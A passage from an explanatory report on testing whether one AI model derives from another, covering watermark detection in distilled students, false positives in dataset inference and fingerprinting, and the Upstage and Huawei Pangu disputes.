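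The test questions also have to match the subject the student trained on. With three-token windows and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the test detected 83 per cent of students on questions from the collection they had trained on. That fell to 10 per cent on a different set of school mathematics questions, 4 per cent on programming and 1 per cent on general conversation. An owner who suspects deliberate copying can guess which skill the developer wanted, but scraped chatbot text could be about almost anything. Further training can also weaken these marks, so a negative result doesn't rule out exposure.

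### How much marked text a test needs

The table compares how much marked text the tests needed. The p-values are from Sander and colleagues, and the detection rates are from *Watermark Basins*, with three-token windows and a 1 per cent false positive rate.

| What the tester has | Share of training text marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training text | 1% | p below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers and training text | 1% | p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
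| Weights only | 5% | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only (2024 method) | 10% | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only (2026 method) | 10% or less | No better than chance |
| Answers only (2026 method) | 75% or more | Over 90% detected |

The experiments are not comparable, so the 2026 method's weaker result at 10 per cent does not show that it is worse than the older one. Sander and colleagues used shorter windows and 100,000 training examples, while the students in *Watermark Basins* had 1,900, so a tenth was 190. When the researchers ran both methods on those students, the older one detected at most 2 per cent of them at any share.

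An owner rarely has a competitor's training text, but may have a log of everything the owner's model wrote for a suspicious account. Sander and colleagues found that such a log helps detect training on the model's outputs even if the competitor used little of it. When 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if the student had trained on a thousandth of the logged text, and below 10⁻³⁰ if it had trained on a tenth.

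Both experiments kept the total amount of training text fixed, so the amount of marked text and its share rose together. They therefore can't show whether 700,000 marked tokens, 5 per cent of the text in the 2024 experiment, would still be detectable among trillions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) lists the marked text's share of all training tokens among the factors that affect detection, along with model size and fine-tuning method. This suggests a fixed amount gets harder to detect as the rest of the data grows. None of the dilution experiments here tested chatbot text scattered through a web scrape used for initial training.

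In *Watermark Basins*, the unmarked text came from the same teacher as the marked text, as it did when Xu and colleagues found that their mark faded with dilution. A student trained on 10 per cent marked text in these experiments had therefore still learned entirely from the teacher. The results show what happens when an owner marks only some answers, but they are less informative about a developer who mixes a few of the teacher's answers with human writing.

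### A student of a student

A mark can reach a second student only if the first student reproduces it, and some students do. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on marked text from two teachers, using 40,000 passages from each. The detector flagged 79 and 81 per cent of the texts those students wrote, compared with about 1 per cent of texts by students of unmarked teachers. *BitMark* (2025) trained an image model on marked pictures from another model of the same design and detected the mark in 99.7 per cent of the new model's pictures, at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

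Neither experiment trained a second model on the student's output, so the detection rate for a student of a student appears to be unmeasured. Multiplying the rates above would not give it. A second student might learn the mark less well because the mark is weaker in the first student's text, or it might learn the mark about as well if it trains on much more of that text.

When a second model rewrites watermarked text, the original mark can be lost. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes a trial in which paraphrasing by a second model cut detection of the original mark from 82 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent, at a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. When the second model added its own mark, the detector found the new mark in about 40 per cent of texts. If a developer trains on a dataset that one model wrote and another rephrased, a test may therefore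 point to the second model.

### Exposure does not identify the collector

*Watermark Basins* tests the null hypothesis that the suspect's answers contain no information about the owner's key. Rejecting it shows that marked text, or text by a model that had learned the mark, probably reached the suspect's training data. The paper describes this as evidence of distillation, but the text could also have come from a web scrape or another developer's dataset.

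The mark doesn't distinguish these routes. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. An answer requested by a competitor through the API would therefore carry the same kind of mark as one posted by a student on a forum. The marked text may not even be Claude's in the ordinary sense, because Claude's translation of a person's writing also carries the watermark.

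Accidental exposure to watermarked text is likely to become more common. About 190 organisations had signed the European Union's code on marking AI-generated content by August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 as supporting text watermarks, and says that copied text keeps the marks. Anthropic offers a detector for marked text but no test for whether a model trained on it.

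A provider could learn more by giving each customer a different key, or by marking only suspicious requests, as Xu and colleagues suggest. A positive result would then narrow the source to certain accounts, but it wouldn't show whether the account holder trained the suspect model, sold the answers, or published them. Determining that would require account records, contracts and the developer's data files.

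### Three possible cut-offs

One could require a minimum share of the training data, direct access to the source, or an intention to reproduce it. The table applies each rule to the routes described earlier. For the first rule, the minimum is half of the fine-tuning data, and only the source's own outputs count towards it.

| Route | Share of fine-tuning data | Direct access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
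| Fine-tuning set built from API answers to imitate the source | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| A few thousand API answers in a large mixture | Not derived | Derived | Depends on why the developer wanted them |
| Public dataset that doesn't name the source | Derived if it supplies most of the data | Not derived | Not derived if the developer didn't know |
| Chatbot text in a web scrape | Not derived | Not derived | Not derived |
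| Resold conversation logs | Derived if they supply most of the data | Unclear | Depends on why the developer bought them |
| Student of a student | Derived from the first student only | Not derived from the teacher | Depends on whether the first student was a go-between |

Of the three rules, only a minimum share depends on what the model learned from. Its weakness is that the share varies with how much of the training data is counted. If someone fine-tuned Llama 2 on 14 million tokens of another model's text and nothing else, that text would be 100 per cent of the fine-tuning data but about 0.0007 per cent of everything Llama 2 had trained on. If the share were measured over all training, almost every distilled student would fall below the minimum, including those that gained a great deal from the outputs. It makes more sense to measure the share within the stage of training that used the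 outputs.

Direct access is easier to prove because providers keep account records. But a rule based on direct access would count a developer who used fifty API answers and exclude one who trained entirely on a million answers from a public dataset. A developer could also avoid being counted by paying someone else to collect the text.

The developer's purpose comes closest to what owners object to, and it distinguishes a developer who scraped the outputs from one who set out to imitate the model. But if purpose defined derivation, two developers could train identical models on the same file and, oddly, only the one who knew where the file came from would have made a derivative. Intention, like permission, helps determine whether the developer did wrong, but not what the model learned from.

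The best of the three is therefore a minimum share, set at half of the data in a distinct stage of training. Half is a convention, and a developer could argue for a higher or lower figure. But the rule counts a student that learned mostly from an unnamed public dataset, without implying that its developer stole anything, and it excludes models that merely absorbed some chatbot text from the web. It also applies only to direct teachers. If a student's teacher had a teacher of its own, the student is derived from its own teacher and only indirectly exposed to the earlier one. Otherwise a single widely used dataset could make thousands of models derivatives of a system that their developers had never used.

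No current test measures this share directly. A test of the weights can come back positive when only 5 per cent of the text was marked, so a positive result can't show that the source supplied most of the data. To claim derivation under this rule, an owner would also need the training files or other evidence of how the developer assembled the dataset.

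## Does rebuilding a published architecture count?

A developer who rebuilds a published architecture copies the layer design and trains the model fully from random initial weights, without using the source model's weights or outputs. Almost no published definition counts the resulting model as derived. An ownership test may still flag it, because models with the same design or training data can resemble each other in ways that look like copying.

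### What a rebuilt model can share

How closely two such models resemble each other depends on how much the developer reuses. Besides the architecture, a developer can reuse the tokenizer, the fixed list of word fragments into which a model splits text. A developer who reuses the full recipe also keeps the training settings and the order of the data. The table assumes that the two models start from different random weights.

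| What the developer reuses | What the two models share | What it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Shapes of the weight matrices, and the typical size of some weights | Raw similarity scores for those weights |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Comparisons of which tokens the models prefer |
| Training data | Knowledge, style and some mistakes | Tests based on answers or on confidence about training examples |
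| Full recipe | All of these, and probably similar abilities | The same tests, usually more strongly |

Two models can share an architecture and still differ internally. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their refusal vectors, patterns of internal activity associated with declining a request. The refusal vectors of eight independently trained models with similar architectures and sizes had an average similarity below 0.01.

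A full recipe may also include the random seed, the number software uses to generate the starting weights. A developer who reused the seed with the same software could start from the same weights as the owner, and Zhu and colleagues would then count the two models as dependent.

### Independent models trained on the same text

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) measured how much harder it is to tell models apart when they share training data. They gave each model the first 50 characters of up to a million web pages and had it continue the text. They trained a classifier to identify which model had written each passage. The first row of the table compares six public models from different developers. The other rows compare models that Suzuki and colleagues trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

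| What differs between the models | Models | Correctly identified | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, data and most other choices | 6 | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size | 3 | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 3 | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights and data order | 3 | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights only | 3 | 39.9% | 33.3% |

Even the last three models were not identical. The classifier judged one passage at a time, so someone with thousands of passages from each model could probably tell them apart. But the three models lacked most of what made the public models easy to recognise. In longer runs of up to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in their initial weights became harder to distinguish as training went on.

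Another experiment is closer to an ownership dispute. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one base model three times on the same examples in different orders, and the classifier matched 40.3 per cent of passages to the model that wrote them. When they instead fine-tuned three separately trained bases on those examples in one order, it matched 40.8 per cent. Models with the same base were therefore about as hard to tell apart as models with different bases. The models were small, though, and the classifier wasn't designed to detect descent.

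One response is to look for traces of the random initialisation instead, as *Transformers Are Born Biased* does with a fingerprint called SeedPrints. The tester feeds both models sequences of random vectors and records which positions in each model's final internal representation tend to have high values. Models with the same initialisation should share more of these positions than expected by chance. The method needs access to both models' internals, so an owner who sees only a suspect model's answers can't use it.

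A tester who can see only a model's answers has to find behaviour that independent models don't share. Wu and colleagues alter a multiple-choice question until the source model picks an answer it would normally be unlikely to pick, then check whether the suspect model picks it too. Very strong alterations also start to work on independent models, so the researchers stop short of the largest possible effect on the source to reduce false matches.

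### When dataset inference flags an innocent model

Dataset inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, looks for traces of an owner's private training set in a suspect model. It depends on independent models not having those traces. The version that needs only the suspect model's answers works on images. The tester adds more and more noise to a photograph until the model's answer changes. Photographs from the model's training set should usually withstand more noise. The owner trains a small scoring model on the source model's results to turn these measurements into scores, and the test compares the scores of private and public photographs.

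In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that in the original trial, the model standing in for an innocent developer's had trained on the same public photographs used to teach the scoring model to recognize innocence. For a fairer trial, they randomly split 50,000 standard training photographs into two halves and trained the owner's model on one and an independent model on the other.

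With only ten private photographs, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's model and 10⁻⁸ for the independent one. Both results would normally support an accusation. On a second dataset, with 100 categories instead of ten, the independent model's p-value was about 0.01. Revealing more private photographs strengthened the false result. Szyller and colleagues tried giving the scoring model more data and making it larger, but the independent model's p-value remained at or below about 10⁻⁷.

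Their explanation is that models trained on the same kind of data learn similar boundaries between categories. A photograph that one model classifies with plenty of room to spare will tend to be easy for the other. For a simplified linear classifier, they calculate the probability of a false positive as

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

Here k is the number of private examples the owner reveals, m is the size of the training set, and D is the number of features that contain only noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, revealing ten examples gives a false positive probability of 49 per cent. Revealing 10,000 lowers it to 31 per cent, and revealing the whole private set lowers it only to 13 per cent. A larger D would reduce false positives further, but when the signal is weak, the added noise also sharply lowers the classifier's accuracy.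 In their example, accuracy could reach 99.9 per cent with 10 noise features but no more than about 62 per cent with 1,000.

The same test can miss someone who stole the data. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's entire private dataset, using photographs altered to cause mistakes, to make it resistant to noise. The model's accuracy fell from 92 to 86 per cent, but the test's p-value rose to 0.15, so the test did not flag the model.

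The false positives could arise in ordinary business. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports the same kind of error and gives the example of two companies that buy data from one vendor. The vendor generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client, so neither company has the other's data, but both datasets have the same statistical patterns.

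Dataset inference for language models has a related problem. It compares documents the owner suspects the model was trained on with documents the owner kept private. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested this on blog posts the model had never seen, and small differences in topic and wording between the two sets caused many false positives. A dishonest owner could choose the private documents to produce a false positive. The proposed remedy is to generate comparison text that closely matches the suspect documents.

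### What protects a design

The law protects a model's design less directly than the phrase "stealing an architecture" implies. A patent can cover a new technique, such as a way of computing attention, and can bind even a developer who invented it independently. But someone has to apply for the patent, and in many countries they must do so before the design is published.

Copyright protects the code an author writes, not the method it carries out. A developer who writes new code from a paper therefore generally needs no permission from its authors, but copying their code requires a licence. A company can instead keep a design secret and sue someone who obtains it improperly, but it loses that protection once it publishes the design.

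Some licences explicitly cover the architecture. Duan (2026), in *Output derivatives clause*, shared a version of the ModelGo licence in which "Model" includes the learned weights and "the model architecture". That version requires anyone who distributes a modification of all or part of the licensed materials to use the same licence. On a literal reading, this covers a modified architecture even if someone trains it from new random weights.

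Once a paper has described the architecture, that clause probably can't do much to stop a rebuild. The licence grants permission under copyright, patents and similar rights, and binds people who use that permission. A developer who works only from the paper doesn't need that permission unless a patent covers the design. The clause has more force against someone who downloads the licensed package and reuses its code. It also gives users permission to use any patent the licensor holds on the architecture.

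If reusing a design were enough to make a model a derivative, nearly every current language model would be a derivative of one model, because nearly all of them use some form of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers described in 2017. One reason to count rebuilt models anyway is that finding a good design can take hundreds of expensive experiments, and a rival who follows a published design avoids most of them. But the designer chose to publish the results, and the rival still has to pay for training.

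An ownership test should therefore not detect a rebuilt model, even if the developer followed the full recipe. If the developer also stole private training data, the owner has a serious complaint about the data, but proving it requires evidence of how the developer got them.

### South Korea's dispute over models built from scratch

In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry had to decide how much a model could reuse and still count as new. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* lists the five contenders in the ministry's national AI project as Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research. The rules required teams to build their models from scratch, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

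On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer. These weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so their cosine similarity is high between any two models.

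For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises while the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before computing the similarity gives their correlation, which is −1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and withdrew the original conclusion. It reports the original score as 0.99. In matching layers, Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.01, and layers that didn't match scored almost the same. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, had a correlation of about 1.0 with GLM. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, used as a control, had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to both Solar and GLM in the most similar layer, so testing even one control model would have shown that the original score was weak evidence of derivation.

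Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a public briefing on January 2 and disclosed training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reported. Kim argued that a from-scratch model may use another model's architectural ideas but not its trained weights. Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004 per cent of Solar, and said this showed that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the rest.

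Kim also denied that Solar had reused GLM's tokenizer. The two vocabularies had about 80,000 entries in common, which is 41 per cent of Solar's 196,000 entries, the figure Kim gave, and 53 per cent of GLM's roughly 150,000. Both percentages are below the 70 per cent that Kim called typical of tokenizers from one family. But comparing tokenizers can't establish whether the weights were copied.

A low LayerNorm correlation doesn't prove independence either, because someone could destroy the correlation by reordering a copied model's internal dimensions. Sionic AI concedes that these weights can't show whether a model was copied and recommends HuRef and REEF. The logs and checkpoints are better evidence because they can show a model developing from its first training steps. The Bloomberg report says the accuser apologised after the public session.

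According to press coverage reposted by MEXC, SK Telecom's inference code, which runs the finished model, resembled DeepSeek's. SK Telecom replied that it had developed the model's foundation independently. Upstage had also used open-source inference code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and it corrected the notice crediting that code.

The ministry found that both companies had designed and trained their own models, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's January 15 briefing. Experts had criticised how the companies credited their references, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that didn't affect whether the companies passed. Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that both were still in the competition after the August round.

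Naver's case was different because it had reused weights. The ministry eliminated it for using an existing open model's weights unchanged in its video and audio encoders. Jie traces the vision encoder's weights to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, and Digital Today reports that Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. SemiAnalysis attributes the audio encoder to Qwen, but the coverage on MEXC also mentions OpenAI. Naver said that it had built the core of the model itself. After the evaluation had ended, it also told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small.

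The ministry objected that Naver had kept the borrowed weights frozen instead of training them further. Whether the weights were frozen makes no difference to an ownership test, because a fine-tuned encoder would still have come from Qwen, and the rest of the model could still be Naver's own work. The ministry was judging how much training each team had done, and said it would award points in later rounds according to the degree of direct training.

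## How does the scope of a claim change the risk of false accusation?

The scope of a claim determines which models a test should detect and which it should clear. For example, a test should clear a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers if DeepSeek claims that the model contains R1's weights, but should detect it if DeepSeek claims that it learned from R1's text. The risk of a false accusation depends largely on how closely the models that should be cleared resemble the source.

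### Which models count as innocent?

A test for copied weights must not flag distilled students, models rebuilt from a published design, or models trained on the same data. This is usually easy, because they all start from different random weights than the original model did. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) trained four small language models using two random initialisations and two datasets. The weight test matched models that shared an initialisation but not models that shared only a dataset.

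If a test's claim covers students, flagging the source's own students is no longer a false accusation, but flagging students of other teachers or models trained on the same web text still is. Some of these models resemble the source as closely as its students do. *TokenPrint* measures how often 13 models begin their answers to factual questions with the same token as DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The four R1 students agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 77 to 85 per cent of questions, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B agreed on 86 per cent, InternLM on 85 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B on 83 per cent. A threshold low enough to flag all four students would also flag the three Qwen models and InternLM. Some of them may have trained on DeepSeek's text, but Qwen2.5-7B came out about three months before DeepSeek-V3, so it can't have learned from that model's answers.

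Narrowing a claim can increase the risk of false accusation. If an owner claims that their model is the suspect's direct parent, the claim is false when their model is really a sibling or grandparent, and those relationships are very hard to rule out. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for direct parents. Of its 411 pairs of models, 22 are a model and its direct parent, and at least 43 others come from the same family. Suppose a test flags exactly those 65 pairs. None of its positives is false if the claim is "same family", but 43 are false if the claim is "direct parent", which gives a false positive rate of 43 out of 389, or 11 per cent.

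### An invented audit of 1,000 models

Suppose an owner audits 1,000 public models. Ten contain the owner's weights, and another 40 were trained on the outputs of the owner's model. The owner can use a weight test for the narrow claim or an output test for the wide one. The error rates below are invented, but they reflect that weight tests are generally more accurate.

| | Narrow claim: copied weights | Wide claim: copied weights or training on outputs |
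|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent models | 990 | 950 |
| Share of true cases found | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| True accusations | 9 | 35 |
| False accusations | About 1 | About 48 |
| Share of accusations that are true | 90% | 42% |

The wide audit finds 26 more derived models and makes about 47 more false accusations. It makes so many false accusations because its 5 per cent false positive rate applies to 950 innocent models, while its 70 per cent detection rate applies to only 50 derived ones. For 90 per cent of its accusations to be true, the wide audit would need a false positive rate of about 0.4 per cent.

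Flagging any of the 40 students is a false accusation under the narrow claim but a correct detection under the wide one. Suppose the owner runs the wide test but announces that every flagged model contains copied weights. At most ten of the roughly 83 accusations would then be true, even though the test worked as expected.

The share of accusations that are true also depends on the base rate, the proportion of tested models that are true cases. If the base rate is π, the share of true cases found is R and the false positive rate is F, then

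share of accusations that are true = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose the owner runs the wide test only on 100 models that already look suspicious for other reasons, and half of them are true cases. The owner will make 35 true accusations and two or three false ones, so 93 per cent will be true. With the narrow test, the share of accusations that are true falls if true cases are rarer. If only one of the 1,000 models were a copy, the owner would make about one false accusation for every true one.

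The wide audit could still help decide which models to investigate. A list of 83 models that includes 35 real derivatives is a good place to start looking for training records or account logs, but it is a poor basis for lawsuits because the other 48 models are not derivatives. *AttnDiff* warns that wrong attributions could bring legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers and discourage people from building on each other's work.

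### Repeated tests and unsuitable controls

An owner who tests many suspects, or tries several tests on one suspect, has more chances of a false match. A developer's risk of being falsely accused also grows with the number of owners who test its model. If 100 owners each run one test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent on an innocent model, the chance of at least one false accusation is 9.5 per cent.

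A stricter threshold can correct for this if its error rate is accurate. The test by Jiang and colleagues, which looks for traces of an owner's secret photographs in an image generator, is meant to flag at most one innocent model in a million. At that rate, the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 innocent models would be at most 0.1 per cent. This limit assumes that the test finds traces of only about five of the 5,000 secret photographs in an innocent model, whereas a positive result requires about 20.

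Now suppose that innocent models trained on similar photographs score as familiar with five in every 1,000 photographs. Each model would then score as familiar with about 25, and this check would flag about 87 per cent of the models. Jiang and colleagues add a second check against reference models, which might clear some of those flagged, but the one-in-a-million limit comes from the first check alone. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that when testing whether a model trained on a particular text, a threshold set on one kind of text may not keep false positives down on another.

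If a test has no theoretical limit on its false positive rate, testers can only estimate that rate by running the test on control models known to be unrelated. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 controls with no false positives. Few published tests have used close to that many.

The choice of controls matters as much as their number. Of the nine models in the *TokenPrint* comparison that aren't R1 students, five came from Microsoft, Meta, Google and Mistral, and none of these agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on more than 73 per cent of questions. With a threshold of 77 per cent, a tester who used only those five as controls would have measured no false positives, while one who used only the other four, all from Chinese labs, would have measured four out of four. Both groups are small, but the Chinese models are the relevant controls if the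 suspect also comes from a Chinese lab and probably trained on similar text.

The best control for a suspected student is often its own base model before the alleged distillation. The R1 student built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79 per cent of questions, compared with 69 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. That suggests some influence from the teacher, which a comparison with the Qwen models would have hidden. But as a group, the four students were not significantly closer to DeepSeek-V3 than the other models from Chinese labs were (p = 0.13).

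Unrelated models with different training recipes can have similar internal representations. Zhang ran REEF, which measures this similarity, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and some early layers scored above 0.8. Zhang suggests that training on tens of trillions of tokens gradually makes models' representations more alike. If so, controls with much less training would score lower, making a score above 0.8 seem like stronger evidence of copying than it is.

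A wide claim also makes it harder to find control models that are unrelated to the source. A tester can usually be confident that two developers started from different random weights, but few developers can rule out that text generated by the source reached their training data through the web. If a control model did learn from the source, it will raise the detection threshold and cause the test to miss real students.

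### When the accuser chooses the evidence

The error rates above assume an honest accuser. Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that also matches independent models. Many tests for image classifiers, like the one by Lukas and colleagues, count how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers as the source model on images the owner has chosen. An honest owner looks for images that fool only the source and its derivatives. But some altered images fool most models trained for the same task, and a dishonest owner can submit those.

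Registering the evidence in advance doesn't prevent this. A timestamp proves that the evidence is older than the suspect model, but images that fool most existing models will probably fool new ones too. *FIT-Print* (2025) reaches the same conclusion after its attacks on three other methods made independent models seem about as close to the source as reused ones, or closer.

Liu and colleagues tried false claims against six tests, each with 100 images. In Lukas and colleagues' test, an independent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94.3 per cent of the dishonest evidence. This exceeded both the threshold averaged from independent and stolen models, 57.5 per cent, and the threshold based only on stolen ones, 87 per cent. Liu and colleagues also tested Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68.4 per cent of the evidence, above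 thresholds of 28.5 and 36 per cent.

An accuser can falsely claim a model that is better than their own. A source with 75 per cent accuracy was enough to claim a model with 86.3 per cent accuracy at the averaged threshold of every test. But the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim falsely.

As a safeguard, the judge can train several independent models, run the accuser's evidence on them, and reject the claim if it matches them all. The judge has to pay for the training. An accuser who files many claims could also learn how to get past those particular models, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The safeguard also requires timestamps. Without them, an accuser could tailor the evidence to one existing suspect, and the check would not catch it because the evidence would not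 match the judge's models.

The judge could also produce the evidence. This takes fairly little work for fingerprints, because the owner only has to register the source model in advance and the judge can wait for a dispute before producing them. For watermarks, owners would have to involve the judge every time they released a model. This approach doesn't work for dataset inference, because a dishonest owner can tamper with the training data that the judge would use.

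As a third option, the accuser can use cryptography to prove that a computer followed the agreed procedure. For a watermark, this proof can't show that the accuser chose the starting images honestly. For a fingerprint, it would have to cover the source's entire training, which Liu and colleagues think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

Developers can protect their own models from false accusation by training them to resist altered images. In one experiment, this reduced the match with dishonest evidence from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The test by Lukas and colleagues would not flag the protected model at the averaged threshold of 57.5 per cent, but another of the six tests, with a threshold of 29 per cent, still would.

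*FIT-Print* proposes a different remedy, a targeted fingerprint, which requires the suspect's outputs to match a specific signature instead of just resembling the source's outputs. This leaves a dishonest accuser less freedom, but targeting alone may not be enough, because two of the six tests that Liu and colleagues defeated also required particular wrong answers.

Of these safeguards, evidence produced by the judge and checked on independent models seems the most practical. Tests that compare weights directly avoid the problem of chosen images, but an accuser could still copy a suspect's published weights and present the copy as the source. The judge therefore needs dated proof that the claimed source came first.

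### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub on July 4, 2025, alleging that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its feed-forward networks to make the experts, and then trains the result further.

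*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how widely the weights are spread in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gives four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The paper rescales the curves so that models of different sizes are comparable, then measures the correlation between two models' curves. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

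They also checked the method on models with known parents. The most relevant was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller model. Its curves stayed very similar to its parent's. zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the accusation also cited a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that it had not built the model by further training another company's model. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. HonestAGI's page has since disappeared from GitHub. The copyright line fits both accounts, because a developer can reuse another company's code without taking its weights.

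The correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen was weaker evidence than it looked. A standard significance test uses zero correlation as its null hypothesis, but unrelated models don't have a correlation of zero here. For two models with 48 layers each, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 is ordinary among the pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared. The useful null hypothesis is that Pangu resembles Qwen no more than an independent model of similar size and depth would.

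Yoon and colleagues had few controls for testing that. Besides Pangu, their collection contained nine Qwen models, three Llama 3.1 models and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The Qwen models are unreliable controls because some may share weights, and correlations within that family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. That leaves four models from other developers, but one of the Llama models is a fine-tune of another. For the feed-forward networks, Yoon and colleagues present one comparison pair, Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model. They call a chance match extremely unlikely but don't measure how often one occurs.

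The statistic itself works better than this suggests, since PDF relies on much the same comparison and rarely failed on LeaFBench. But a correlation between weights is evidence only about where the weights came from. The paper went well beyond that when it suggested that Huawei had violated copyright and fabricated its technical report.

Zhang's test provides much stronger evidence of copying. It uses the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have 101,486 tokens in common, and each token's embedding has 5,120 dimensions. The test has three steps:

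1. Find the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's.
2. Pair each dimension in one model with a dimension in the other, so that the entries of the rotation for those pairs have the highest possible total, c.
3. Calculate how likely so high a total would be if the rotation were random, as it should be for independent models.

For n dimensions, the p-value is roughly n! × e^(−c²/2), where c is the total score of the best pairing. The factor n! is the number of possible pairings, and it corrects for choosing the best one. With 5,120 dimensions, chance could account for a score of up to about 278, and a perfect match would score 5,120. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value of about 10^(−3,222,000). Other parts of the two models also matched, including their attention weights.

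Zhang doesn't take that p-value literally, because rounding errors could greatly exaggerate it. Correcting for them might halve the total, which would still give a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The test also found no match in any of three pairs of unrelated public models. Three pairs are too few to measure a false positive rate, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that independent models line up at random. The gap between 278 and 3,862 is so large that moderate errors in that assumption would probably not matter.

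The test doesn't show which model came first. Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, partly because Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. A match could also come from a close relative of the named source. For example, the test matched Qwen2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B.

Huawei's account and Zhang's conclusion can't both be right. The technical evidence strongly favours shared weights, although the original correlation alone did not establish this. Huawei could support its account most directly by disclosing training logs and early checkpoints, as Upstage did in South Korea.

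### How to state a claim

A well-stated claim includes the alleged relationship, the null hypothesis, the control models, the error rate on those controls, and any other relationships that would produce the same evidence. The table gives these for the Pangu claim and for a claim that a model was trained on R1's text.

| | Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B | A suspected student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship alleged | Pangu reuses Qwen's trained weights | The suspect was trained on R1's outputs |
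| Null hypothesis | The two models' embeddings line up only as well as chance allows | R1's lead over other possible teachers is no greater than the chosen threshold |
| Controls | Three unrelated pairs of public models, and small models that share only their training data | Students of other teachers, models with similar training data, and the suspect's own base |
| Error rate on the controls | No false positives, but too few pairs to give a useful rate | Unknown for models with no teacher; 5 wrong accusations in 19 controlled trials with the true teacher missing |
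| What the evidence can't tell apart | Copying from Qwen2.5-14B, copying from a close relative, and copying in the other direction | Deliberate distillation, use of a public dataset of R1's answers, and training on another R1 student's text |

An accuser who screened many models should report how many, because a p-value of 0.001 is much weaker evidence if the suspect was the closest match among 1,000 models than if it was the only one tested.

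## Which models do licences and terms of service reach?

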